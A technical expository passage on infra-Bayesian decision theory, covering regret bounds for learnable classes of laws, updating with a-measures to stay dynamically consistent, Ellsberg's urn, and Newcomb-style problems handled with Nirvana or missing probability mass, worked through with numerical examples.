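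There may be many optimal policies, and some of them can incur needless losses. Kosoy gives an example in the discussion of the essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, with numbers slightly changed here to keep the loss between 0 and 1. Suppose each observation is good or bad, and a bad one adds 0.9 to the loss. The agent can play a useless action that adds 0.1 or a harmless one that adds nothing. Under the law that permits every environment, always playing the harmless action has a worst-case loss of 0.9, which occurs when every observation is bad. A policy that plays the useless action after each good observation and the harmless one otherwise has the same worst case, because a good observation followed by the useless action adds only 0.1, while a bad observation adds 0.9. Both policies are therefore optimal under this law.

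A more informative law in the prior can break the tie. Suppose a second law says that each observation is good with probability at least 0.1, whatever happened before. Under this law, the worst case for always playing the free action is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The worst case for the careless policy is 0.81 + 0.01γ, because it wastes 0.1 after a tenth of the observations. If γ > 0, any positive weight on the second law makes the careless policy suboptimal.

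### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

The classical theorem on learnable classes also holds for laws. It again requires a prior that gives every hypothesis positive probability, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls a *non-dogmatic* prior.

**Theorem.** Let Λ₁, Λ₂, … be a learnable class of laws, and let ζ be a prior with ζ(Λᵢ) > 0 for every i. Then any family of infra-Bayes-optimal policies for ζ learns the class.

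The proof uses only the definitions. Let R(π, γ) be the infra-Bayes regret of π. Let π_γ be a family that learns the class, and let π*_γ be an infra-Bayes-optimal family.

1. **The average regret of the learning family goes to zero.** Take any ε > 0 and choose N so large that the laws after the Nth have total prior weight below ε/2. Regret is at most 1, so these laws contribute less than ε/2 to R(π_γ, γ). The first N laws are finitely many, so for all γ close enough to 1 the regret of π_γ is below ε/2 on each of them, and so is their contribution. Hence R(π_γ, γ) < ε.
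2. **The optimal family does at least as well.** By definition, R(π*_γ, γ) ≤ R(π_γ, γ).
3. **A small average forces each term to be small.** No regret is negative, so ζ(Λⱼ) · Reg(π*_γ, Λⱼ, γ) ≤ R(π*_γ, γ) for every j. Dividing by the prior weight gives

Reg(π*_γ, Λⱼ, γ) ≤ R(π_γ, γ) / ζ(Λⱼ),

and the right-hand side goes to 0 as γ → 1. ∎

The conclusion also covers environments that aren't on anybody's list. If the true environment μ is compatible with Λⱼ, then the expected loss of π*_γ in μ is at most its worst-case loss under Λⱼ, and so

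E[L_γ under μ^π*_γ] ≤ min over π of E_{Λⱼ(π)}[L_γ] + R(π_γ, γ) / ζ(Λⱼ).

In the limit, the agent does at least as well as if it had known from the start that Λⱼ holds. If several of its laws hold, this is true for each, so the strongest guarantee applies.

An agent can meet the guarantee and still do worse than it could in μ itself. Suppose arm a loses with probability 0.45 on every pull. Only law 2 holds, and it guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5 per pull. An agent can achieve that by pulling b forever, but it then loses 0.05 more per pull on average than it would by pulling a.

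#### The two arms again, with a million pulls

Arm b was the better choice for a single pull at p = 1/2, but with many pulls, a patient agent has to try arm a. Assume that each pull obeys the intervals above and that nature may vary the probabilities within them. Pulling b forever has an infra-Bayes regret of 0.05 at every γ. When γ = 0.999999, which corresponds to a horizon of about a million pulls, the agent does better if it pulls a 2,000 times, then continues with a until its average loss so far exceeds 0.45, at which point it switches to b for good.

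Under law 1, each pull of a loses with probability at most 0.4. The chance that the average loss exceeds 0.45 at or after the end of the trial is below 1%, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values. A needless switch to b raises the loss by at most 0.1 per pull, so the regret against law 1 is below 0.001.

Under law 2, arm a may look good for a long time and then turn bad. But as long as its average loss stays at or below 0.45, the agent loses less than it would with b. The extra loss comes from the trial or from the pull that triggers the switch, and it is at most 2,000 × (1 − γ) = 0.002.

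This policy's infra-Bayes regret is therefore below 0.0015. The optimal policy's infra-Bayes regret can't be higher, so by step 3 the optimal policy's regret against either law is below 0.0015/0.5 = 0.003. Pulling b forever has an average regret of 0.05, so it is no longer optimal.

#### Which classes are learnable

The argument works for more than these two laws. In a *robust bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses among finitely many arms, and each arm has a credal set of outcome distributions that the agent doesn't know. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that every class of robust bandits is learnable. The agent usually plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far. It tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them.

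Let ℓ* be the lowest worst-case expected loss of any arm. After enough trials, the arm that achieves it will have an average loss of at most about ℓ*. The agent plays another arm only while that arm's average is at least as low, so the agent's average can't stay much above ℓ*, whatever nature does. Nature knows the agent's policy and may keep losses low for a while to mislead the agent, but those low losses also reduce the agent's average. Later work on robust bandits replaces this limiting result with explicit rates.

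The essay also credits Kosoy with a broader result for supra-POMDPs, which are processes with hidden states and set-valued transitions. A class of supra-POMDPs is learnable if each has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever nature does. The result doesn't cover the tiger example because no policy can bring the tigers back from extinction.

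A countable class of laws is learnable if every finite subclass is. Suppose that for each n some family of policies learns the first n laws. At a given γ, let the agent use the nth family for the largest n up to 1/(1 − γ) such that this family's regret is below 1/n on each of the first n laws. If there is no such n, the agent uses the first family. Every fixed n eventually meets both conditions as γ → 1, so the n in use grows without bound and the regret on each law goes to 0.

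Some classes of laws are not learnable. One consists of HeavenHell and its swapped twin, since every environment is also a law. Finding an infra-Bayes-optimal policy is also usually intractable, as is finding a Bayes-optimal one, so researchers mostly look for simpler algorithms with low regret against every law in a class.

#### How finely to divide the possibilities

An agent can still learn very little from a learnable class if the laws in it are too coarse. Appel compares two coins. Nature fixes the first coin's unknown bias at the start, but can choose a new bias for the second before each flip. Suppose the agent predicts the flips and loses 1 for each error.

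Suppose a single law contains all the fixed biases. A fair coin makes every policy wrong half the time, so no policy has a worst-case loss below 1/2. An agent that ignores the flips and alternates between predicting heads and tails has a worst-case loss of 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Its regret against this law therefore tends to 0 even though it learns nothing, and it is still wrong on half the flips when the coin lands heads 90% of the time.

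If each of the biases 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 has its own law, low regret requires the agent to learn the bias, and its loss on the coin with 90% heads must approach 0.1. For the coin that nature can bias afresh before each flip, no deterministic policy has a worst-case loss below 1, so every policy has zero regret. The agent can learn only differences between its laws.

### Why do laws get probabilities when their members get none?

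Readers have found this combination odd. Each environment contains probabilities, a law is a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them, and the prior then assigns probabilities to the laws. If the truth is outside the agent's list of hypotheses, it's hard to see what the probability of a law could mean. One reader thought a consistent infra-Bayesian would hold a credal set of laws and minimise the largest regret.

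Kosoy gave four answers. The first is that classical reinforcement learning uses both average regret over a prior and the highest regret over a class, and infra-Bayesianism adopts both. The second is that the average is optional. Kosoy's papers with co-authors prove bounds that hold uniformly over a class of laws, without a prior.

Her third answer allows for the reader's proposal. The agent can hold a credal set of priors over laws and judge a policy by its highest infra-Bayes regret over that set. A set with one prior gives infra-Bayes regret, and the set of all priors gives the highest regret on any single law. With a credal set, minimising the highest regret can differ from minimising the highest loss. For the single pull of the two arms, suppose p can be anything from 0.78 to 1. Arm a has an average worst-case loss of up to 0.51, so an agent that minimises its highest loss picks b. But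 the infra-Bayes regret of a is at most 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088, while that of b can reach 0.1, so an agent that minimises its highest regret picks a.

The fourth answer is that infra-Bayes regret is a natural measure of how much worse the policy does than an optimal policy chosen with knowledge of the right law. In the example, this difference is 0.05. This answer explains why one would subtract the best achievable loss, but it assumes the average over laws that the readers were questioning.

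Kosoy's follow-up deals with that average more directly. The truth isn't on the list, but the list probably contains an informative law that the truth satisfies. We can imagine starting with a prior over complete descriptions that favours simple ones but is far too hard to compute with. If we replace each description with a manageable law that it satisfies, we get a prior over laws, in which each law's probability is the total weight of the descriptions it replaced.

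The weights can also be read as priorities rather than probabilities. A complicated law takes longer to learn, so no policy can have equally low regret on laws of unlimited complexity. A designer who gives complicated laws less weight accepts more regret on them, and the factor 1/ζ(Λⱼ) in the proof reflects this trade-off.

The second reading seems safer, because under the first the weights depend on which law replaces which description, and a given description satisfies many laws. The theorem holds for any choice of weights that are all positive, but an impatient agent's behaviour depends on their values, as the threshold of 0.8 showed.

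### Does worst-case reasoning paralyse the agent?

Another objection is that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from anything likely. One reader pointed out that he would have a stroke and die within seconds in the worst case, but he doesn't plan his life around that. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. The agent applies the minimax rule within each law, but it has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly. She summarised this by saying that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

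Averaging worst cases over the prior supports part of this reply. Suppose we add a third law to the two-arm example, with weight 0.05, under which either arm may lose with any probability. Its worst case is 1 for both arms, so it adds 0.05 to both averages, and the agent still picks a if law 1 has more than 80% of the remaining weight. In general, a law does not affect the choice if all policies have the same worst case under it. If the agent had pooled the third law with the others, both arms would have had a worst case of 1, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer either.

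A hopeless law can still favor some policies over others. Another reader imagined a meteor that might strike at any time, and worried that the agent would spend its days on tearful goodbyes. Suppose goodbyes reduce the loss from 1 to 0.99 if the meteor can strike, and add 0.3 to the loss in ordinary life. An agent with a single law covering both cases compares worst-case losses of 1 and 0.99, so it says goodbye. If the agent instead has a separate meteor law with a weight of 0.05, goodbyes reduce its expected loss by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 and increase it by 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so it carries on as usual. Appel replied that the agent should have ordinary probabilistic uncertainty between a law with the meteor and a law without it, instead of one law that leaves everything about the meteor open.

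Kosoy's reply works less well when the agent can't safely find out which law holds. Suppose a precaution adds a loss of 0.01 per step. Under one law, with prior weight 0.05, nature may kill the agent at any step without the precaution, which means a loss of 1 on every step from then on. Under the other law, with weight 0.95, there is no danger. Taking the precaution forever gives a loss of 0.01, while never taking it gives a worst-case loss of 0.05 when averaged over the prior. Stopping after a while is no better than continuing, because it only delays the risk. So the optimal policy takes the precaution forever, at every γ, and if the danger doesn't exist, the agent never finds out.

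These two laws aren't learnable together, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The same thing would happen to a Bayesian with two ordinary environments, one where skipping the precaution is fatal and one where it is harmless. The permanent caution comes from the trap, and neither theory has a good solution to traps.

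## Updating on an observation without abandoning the original plan

In the example with two arms and two laws, the posterior probability of law 1 after a loss on arm a could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.8, depending on which probabilities nature had picked. An agent that revises its beliefs as it goes needs a rule for such cases, and that rule should also keep it from dropping a good plan partway through.

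*Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) describes *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that updated preferences respect the choices an agent made beforehand for each contingency. If two policies differ only in what they do after some history h, the agent should rank them in the same order before the start and after observing h. The plan that was best beforehand then stays best after each observation.

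Bayesian updating on a history h automatically preserves the original plan, because expected loss is a sum of contributions from the possible histories, and changing behaviour after h affects only h's contribution. A worst-case expectation isn't such a sum, because the worst distribution for a policy depends on the whole policy.

### Ellsberg's urn in two stages

The examples from here on use rewards. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, red has probability 1/3, black has an unknown probability b, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − b. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it isn't, the agent guesses red or black and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is correct.

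The best plan is to name black. This amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3, whereas planning to name red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3.

Now the announcer says "not yellow". Suppose the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set:

| b | Probability of "not yellow" | Red, after the announcement | Black, after the announcement |
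| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0, so the agent names red, even though its original plan already covered this announcement. If it foresees the switch before the draw, it knows that its overall guarantee is 1/3 instead of 2/3, and it would pay up to a third of the prize to have someone take the later choice away.

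The agent switches because the worst case for black is b = 0. But in that case the ball is yellow two times out of three, and the agent wins without naming anything. The original plan was good because the yellow balls made up for any shortage of black ones. Kosoy said on AXRP that the general problem is that the best policy may hedge between branches, but an agent that conditions every distribution ignores the branches that didn't happen.

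Conditioning also discards information about how well each distribution predicted the observation. A distribution that gave it a probability of 0.5 and one that gave it 0.01 count equally afterwards.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store the missing information in the belief itself. An *a-measure* (short for "affine measure") is a pair (wP, c), where P is a probability distribution, w ≥ 0 is a weight and c ≥ 0 is a constant offset. It gives a reward function f the value

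w · E_P[f] + c.

An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with w = 1 and c = 0. For a set of a-measures, let V(f) be the lowest value that any member gives to f.

Suppose the agent observes an event H. Let g be the reward that it would have received, under its policy, if H had not happened. The update has three steps:

1. **Restrict.** Keep only the part of each measure that lies on H, without scaling it back up to a total of 1.
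2. **Add the offset.** Add to c the expected reward from outside H, which is w times the expectation under P of g on the destinies where H does not happen.
3. **Normalise.** Shift and rescale all values so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1:

V′(f) = (V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this reward form and use it in a software agent. In the loss form, the offset is the expected loss outside H, and V takes the highest value instead of the lowest.

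In the urn example, H is "not yellow" and g = 1, because yellow wins the prize. The distribution with black probability b becomes an a-measure with mass 1/3 on red, mass b on black and an offset of 2/3 − b. Naming red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 in the worst case. Naming black is worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b. Normalising changes nothing because V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1, so the agent names black as planned.

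With the masses but no offset, the agent would still have switched, because red would be worth 1/3 and black would be worth b, which can be 0.

The rule is dynamically consistent in general. After the first two steps, the value of f under each a-measure is the expected reward on H plus the expected reward outside H. This sum equals the whole plan's initial value under that a-measure. The worst cases are therefore the same as before, and normalising cannot change their order.

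If the belief is a single distribution P, the offset c is the same whatever the agent does next. Then V(f) = P(H) · E_P[f | H] + c, V(0) = c and V(1) = P(H) + c, so

V′(f) = E_P[f | H].

This is Bayes' rule. The reward outside H has dropped out, which is why a Bayesian never needs to keep track of it.

Normalisation fails when V(1) = V(0), that is, when nothing that happens on H can affect the worst case. The Bayesian counterpart is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

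Each update on a new observation adds to the offset. Updating repeatedly gives the same result as updating once on all the observations together, as long as g stays the same. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with publishing an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences and without a-measures.

### Why credal sets are not enough

The updated urn belief contains measures with total masses from 1/3 to 1 and offsets from 2/3 to 0, so it is not a set of probability distributions. For any rewards between 0 and 1, however, the member with b = 2/3 gives the lowest value. This member has a total mass of 1 and no offset, so the agent behaves as if it held a single probability distribution, with probability 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black.

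This simplification depends on yellow paying the full prize. Suppose that it pays 1/2. The offset is then half of 2/3 − b, and V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 2/3. After normalising, the member for b has mass 1/2 on red, mass 3b/2 on black and an offset of 1/2 − 3b/4. Two bets on black now have these values:

- With a prize of 1, the bet is worth 3b/2 + 1/2 − 3b/4 = 1/2 + 3b/4, with a worst case of 1/2.
- With a prize of 1/2, it is worth 3b/4 + 1/2 − 3b/4 = 1/2 for every b.

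Halving the prize leaves the worst case unchanged. No credal set (a set of ordinary probability distributions) can represent this belief, because halving all rewards would halve its worst-case expectation.

Crisp beliefs are therefore not closed under updating: an agent can start with a credal set and need something more general after one observation. The same goes for crisp causal laws. To update a law on a history h, the agent fixes what its policy does everywhere except after h. Each way of continuing from h then has its own set of a-measures. (Beliefs with missing probability mass have a separate use in describing predictors.)

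### Updating a prior over laws

The rule also settles what happens to the weights in a prior. Write Vᵢ for the worst-case value under law i after the first two steps. The mixed law has the value Σᵢ ζ(Λᵢ) · Vᵢ(f), and normalising this gives a weighted average of the normalised values Vᵢ′(f), in which law i has a weight proportional to

ζ(Λᵢ) · (Vᵢ(1) − Vᵢ(0)).

This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the difference Vᵢ(1) − Vᵢ(0) in place of the probability of the observation. If nothing that could still happen matters under a law, the difference for that law is 0, and so is its weight in the updated prior. The agent then plans for the laws under which its choices matter.

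For the two arms, suppose that the first pull of arm a has brought a loss and that the agent still has something to decide. If the pull had brought no loss, the agent would have received a final reward of g. Under a law where the probability of a loss lies between l and u, the difference works out as (1 − g)l + gu. With equal prior weights, the updated weight of law 1 is:

| Reward g if there had been no loss | Difference, law 1 (0.2 to 0.4) | Difference, law 2 (0.1 to 0.9) | Updated weight of law 1 |
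| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

Law 1 now has a single weight, but that weight depends on how much the agent stood to gain if it had observed something else. The weight is better read as a measure of how much the law matters to the remaining decision than as a degree of belief.

### What the update depends on

An updated infra-Bayesian belief is specific to one reward function, whereas a Bayesian posterior summarises the evidence in a form that anyone with the same prior can use for any purpose. In the urn game, let y be the reward for a yellow ball. Planning to name red guarantees 1/3 for every y, and planning to name black guarantees 2y/3. After hearing "not yellow", the agent should therefore name black if y is above 1/2 and red if it is below, even though the agent can no longer win y.

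The update also depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. For example, suppose the agent sees a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It has a law generated by two environments, "copy" and "reverse", which give these rewards:

| Coin | Answer | Reward in "copy" | Reward in "reverse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
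| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees 0.5. If the coin shows heads and the agent conditions each environment separately on that observation, both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

With the infra-Bayesian update, the offsets break the tie. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offset is 0.5 in "copy" and 0.25 in "reverse". Before normalising, saying "heads" is then worth 1 in "copy" and 0.25 in "reverse", while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case. If the agent would instead have made the mistake of saying "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. "Heads" is then worth 0.5 and 0.25, and "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75, so "heads" has the better worst case.

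Economists use the term *consequentialism* for the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) explains that an ambiguity-averse agent generally has to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism. In the paper's experiment, people made choices about a variant of the three-colour urn before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles, while most ambiguity-averse participants violated at least one.

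One reader of Appel and Kosoy's work doubted that this was the right principle to give up. He changed the coin example so that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads earns 0.1 in "reverse". After heads, saying "heads" then guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, but the updated agent still says "tails". He asked why the agent should defer to its earlier self.

From the earlier point of view, the agent is right, because matching the coin guarantees only 0.3 overall, while always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. Kosoy replied that one can ask the same question about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to a subjective prior. She added that guarantees such as regret bounds are stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. She allowed exceptions when an agent has reason to trust its later reasoning more,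 for example because it has since run some computations.

This defence seems strong for a learning algorithm, because a designer judges the algorithm by its performance over all branches. It is weaker as an argument that every rational agent must care about branches it knows did not happen.

### Alternatives that keep ordinary distributions

Agents can achieve dynamic consistency without a-measures. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) does this by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set. On the urn, for example, dropping the distributions with b below 1/6 is enough. Black then has a probability of at least (1/6)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3 after "not yellow", which matches the guarantee for red, so black is still a best choice. This approach has the same drawback, since the subset depends on the preferences, the event and the available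 choices. Hanany and colleagues give algorithms for calculating these updates. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other decision rules, including minimax regret with multiple priors.

The main alternative restricts the sets to rectangular ones, like those of supra-MDPs with observable states. A general credal set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with conditional probabilities from any members, possibly a different one after each observation. The worst case for a plan then combines separate worst cases after each observation, so an agent can condition every member and stay consistent. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, credit Sarin and Wakker (1998) and Epstein and Schneider (2003) with showing that rectangularity is necessary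 and sufficient for worst-case preferences to be dynamically consistent.

The urn's credal set is not rectangular for an announcement of whether the ball is yellow. Let q be the probability of "not yellow" and r the probability of red given "not yellow". Each ranges from 1/3 to 1, but their product must be 1/3 because a third of the balls are red. The set is rectangular, however, for an announcement of whether the ball is red. Red has probability 1/3 under every member, and given "not red", the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1. So the order in which information arrives determines whether ordinary conditioning is safe.

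Any set can be enlarged to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, as Bastianello and colleagues describe. For the announcement about yellow, this means letting q and r vary independently. The enlarged set includes an urn with only red balls (q = r = 1), so planning to name black now guarantees 0. Planning to name red still guarantees 1/3, so the agent consistently prefers red before and after the announcement. But it has lost the knowledge that a third of the balls are red, and it has given up a plan that guaranteed 2/3 under the original set.

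Enlargement is especially harmful to learning. It turns a coin with a fixed but unknown bias into one whose bias nature can change before each flip, so past flips no longer provide any information about future ones. For a supra-MDP whose transition probabilities really can change at every step, rectangularity has no downside, and an agent can plan backwards and update without offsets.

### A policy chosen in advance

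An agent can also avoid the problem by never updating. It chooses an infra-Bayes-optimal policy by comparing worst cases over whole destinies, then follows it. The policy already specifies an action after every history. In the urn example, the policy is "if the ball isn't yellow, name black". Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that this approach works with plain sets of distributions.

Such an agent can still learn. For example, a bird that follows the rule "stay with a lever that gave seeds, otherwise switch" responds to what it observes without revising any beliefs. The theorem on learnable classes is about policies chosen this way, so it doesn't depend on the update rule. Kosoy has since said that she isn't sure the update rule was necessary, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

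The reason to update is to save computation. With two actions and two observations, a deterministic policy for ten steps must specify an action after each of 1,023 reachable histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare. An agent that updates can leave most of these decisions until they come up. But the infra-Bayesian update saves less work than Bayes' rule, because the offset requires the agent to know what it would have done on the branches that didn't happen and how well that would have gone. Appel called this knowledge a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet.

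## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

A crisp causal law lets the world respond to what the agent has done, but not to what the agent would do in other circumstances or will do later. In *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an infallible predictor called Omega responds to the agent's choice before the agent makes it. The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that holds a reward of 1. Omega has already put a reward of 10 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

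| Closed box | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 10 | 11 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects, and it recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what one should expect given that one has taken it, and it recommends taking one box.

### What a causal law recommends

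A law that follows the order of events has to fix the contents before the agent chooses. Two environments, "full" and "empty", generate this law. Taking one box has a worst case of 0 and taking both has a worst case of 1, so the agent takes both and gets 1. This choice doesn't depend on the worst-case rule, because taking both yields 1 more than taking one in each environment. A Bayesian with any prior over the two environments would also take both.

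The law is true but weak. Like the law generated by "always 0" and "always 1", it has a compatible environment in which the action determines the outcome. Here, that environment gives a reward of 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both. If a modeller used it as the hypothesis, even a classical agent would take one box. But the hypothesis would treat the choice as a cause of the contents, and some of the harder problems below have no such environment.

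### Ruling out false predictions

The infra-Bayesian repair lets nature choose Omega's prediction, which determines the contents. The agent's action can then contradict the prediction:

| Prediction | Closed box | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | Full | 10 | Contradiction |
| Both boxes | Empty | Contradiction | 1 |

In Kosoy and Appel's older formulation, a contradiction leads to *Nirvana*, an imaginary observation that gives the agent the best possible reward or an infinite one. Nature minimizes the agent's reward, so it avoids predictions that would lead to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore a reward of 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

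The newer formulation gives contradictory histories no probability mass. Let the loss be 1 − r/11 for a reward of r. Taking one box then has a loss of 1/11 if Omega predicted it and 0 if Omega didn't, because a history without mass adds nothing to the expected loss. The worst-case loss is therefore 1/11 for taking one box (a reward of 10) and 10/11 for taking both (a reward of 1). This formulation needs losses rather than rewards because a missing history contributes 0, which is the best possible loss but the worst possible reward.

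The repaired model drops the requirement that a crisp causal law's generators be environments, which assign the next observation a total probability of 1 after every history and action. Its generators are *semi-environments*, whose total may be less than 1 or even 0. They still respond only to past actions, but an action can now remove the mass of the whole history that led to it. What is possible at a given step can therefore differ between two policies that haven't yet diverged. The Nirvana version keeps the definition of a crisp causal law and adds an observation that never really occurs.

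### Supracontributions

A *contribution* on a finite set X assigns each element a nonnegative number, with a total of at most 1. A *supracontribution* is a set Θ of contributions with four properties:

- Θ contains the zero contribution.
- Θ is closed.
- Θ is convex.
- Θ is downward closed, meaning that if θ belongs to Θ, so does every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ.

The expected loss under Θ is the maximum of Σ θ(x)L(x) over its members. Any credal set becomes a supracontribution if we add all the smaller contributions. This doesn't change its worst-case expected loss, because reducing mass can't increase the expected value of a nonnegative loss. The smallest supracontribution, {0}, represents a contradiction and gives every loss function an expected value of 0. Unlike the a-measures in an updated belief, contributions have no offset.

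A distribution P can also belong to a supracontribution Θ to a degree, which is the largest p between 0 and 1 for which pP is in Θ. For a credal set this degree is always 0 or 1, so Kosoy and Appel call credal sets crisp and the general case *fuzzy*.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of belief by how the outcome may depend on the policy.

A *causal* belief comes from a set of environments, as the bird's beliefs about its levers do.

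A *pseudocausal* belief also lets actions rule out destinies. If we take any possibility for a policy π and remove the mass of every destiny that another policy π′ would not produce, the result must be among the possibilities for π′. Nature may therefore predict π when the agent follows π′, but histories in which the agent's actions contradict this prediction lose their mass.

The repaired model of *counterfactual mugging* is pseudocausal. In this problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. No environment can represent the problem, because the outcome after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

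The repair makes the agent plan to pay. Suppose the losses are scaled so that gaining $10,000 is 0, gaining nothing is 0.99 and losing $100 is 1. If the agent's policy is to pay and Omega predicts this correctly, the expected loss is 0.5. If nature chooses a false prediction of refusal, heads leads to a contradiction, which adds no loss, and tails contributes 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying, compared with 0.99 for refusing. The agent still pays after seeing heads if it follows the policy it chose in advance or updates with offsets.

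An *acausal* belief may depend on the policy in any way, including on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent sees the box's contents before choosing, and Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

### When the repair preserves the best policy

The general result concerns *Newcombian problems*, which are episodes of fixed length in which the distribution over the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy. For a Newcombian problem ν, the repaired model M_ν is a supra-POMDP whose hidden state contains a predicted policy and the observations so far. At the start of each episode, nature may pick any policy as the prediction. Observations follow ν as long as the agent acts as predicted, and an action that differs from the prediction leads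 to {0}.

The problem ν satisfies *pseudocausality* if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π*'s choices is also optimal. So a worse policy must, with positive probability, do something that π* would not do.

**Theorem.** Suppose ν satisfies pseudocausality and the agent faces it repeatedly. As γ → 1, the lowest worst-case expected loss in M_ν converges to the lowest expected loss in ν. In this limit, any family of policies that is optimal for M_ν is also optimal for ν.

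One half of the proof follows from the fact that Nature can always predict correctly. Every policy's worst-case loss in M_ν is therefore at least its true expected loss in ν, so the repaired model may overestimate a policy's loss but never underestimates it.

For the other half, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. By pseudocausality, any false prediction that makes an episode worse than the optimum also risks a contradiction. Each such episode therefore leaves at most a fraction α < 1 of the probability mass, and after m of them the total expected loss is at most αᵐ. False predictions therefore cause no loss in the limit, because a few bad episodes barely affect a patient agent and αᵐ is close to zero when m is large.

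### A prediction about a situation that may never arise

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't satisfy pseudocausality. Its four policies have these rewards:

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | True reward | Worst case in the repaired model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take one | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | Take one | 10 | 1 |
| Take one | Take both | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | 1 | 1 |

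Suppose the agent would take both boxes if the closed one were empty, but only one box if it were full. Nature can falsely predict that the agent would always take both, and leave the closed box empty. The agent then takes both, as predicted. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent never sees one, so its actions never contradict the prediction. The repaired model guarantees the agent 1 whatever it would do on seeing a full box, so the model gives it no reason to take only one box in that case.

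Transparency alone doesn't cause this problem. Suppose Omega instead leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both *on seeing it empty*. The best policy is to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns 11. The repaired model also guarantees 11, because if Nature left the box empty, the agent would take one box and contradict the prediction.

#### What a little noise does

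In the harder version, Omega fills the box with probability ε = 0.01 even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. If that prediction is false, the agent now has a 1% chance of seeing the box full and proving the prediction wrong by taking only that box.

With infinite Nirvana, this is enough in a single episode, since a 1% chance of an infinite reward is still infinite. With missing mass, the agent needs many episodes. In one episode, "both if empty, one if full" has a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, the same as always taking both. But over n episodes, nature can make m false predictions only by giving up all but 0.99ᵐ of the mass. The average loss per episode is then

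0.99ᵐ · (1 + 9m/n)/11.

Once n reaches 891, the loss is largest at m = 0, where nature always predicts correctly. The worst-case loss is then 1/11, which corresponds to the full reward of 10. Always taking both still has a loss of 0.9 per episode.

Infinite Nirvana makes more problems tractable, but it also gives an agent an infinite incentive to pursue any chance of a contradiction, however small. Appel therefore came to prefer a finite reward.

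### How far this improves on causal and evidential decision theory

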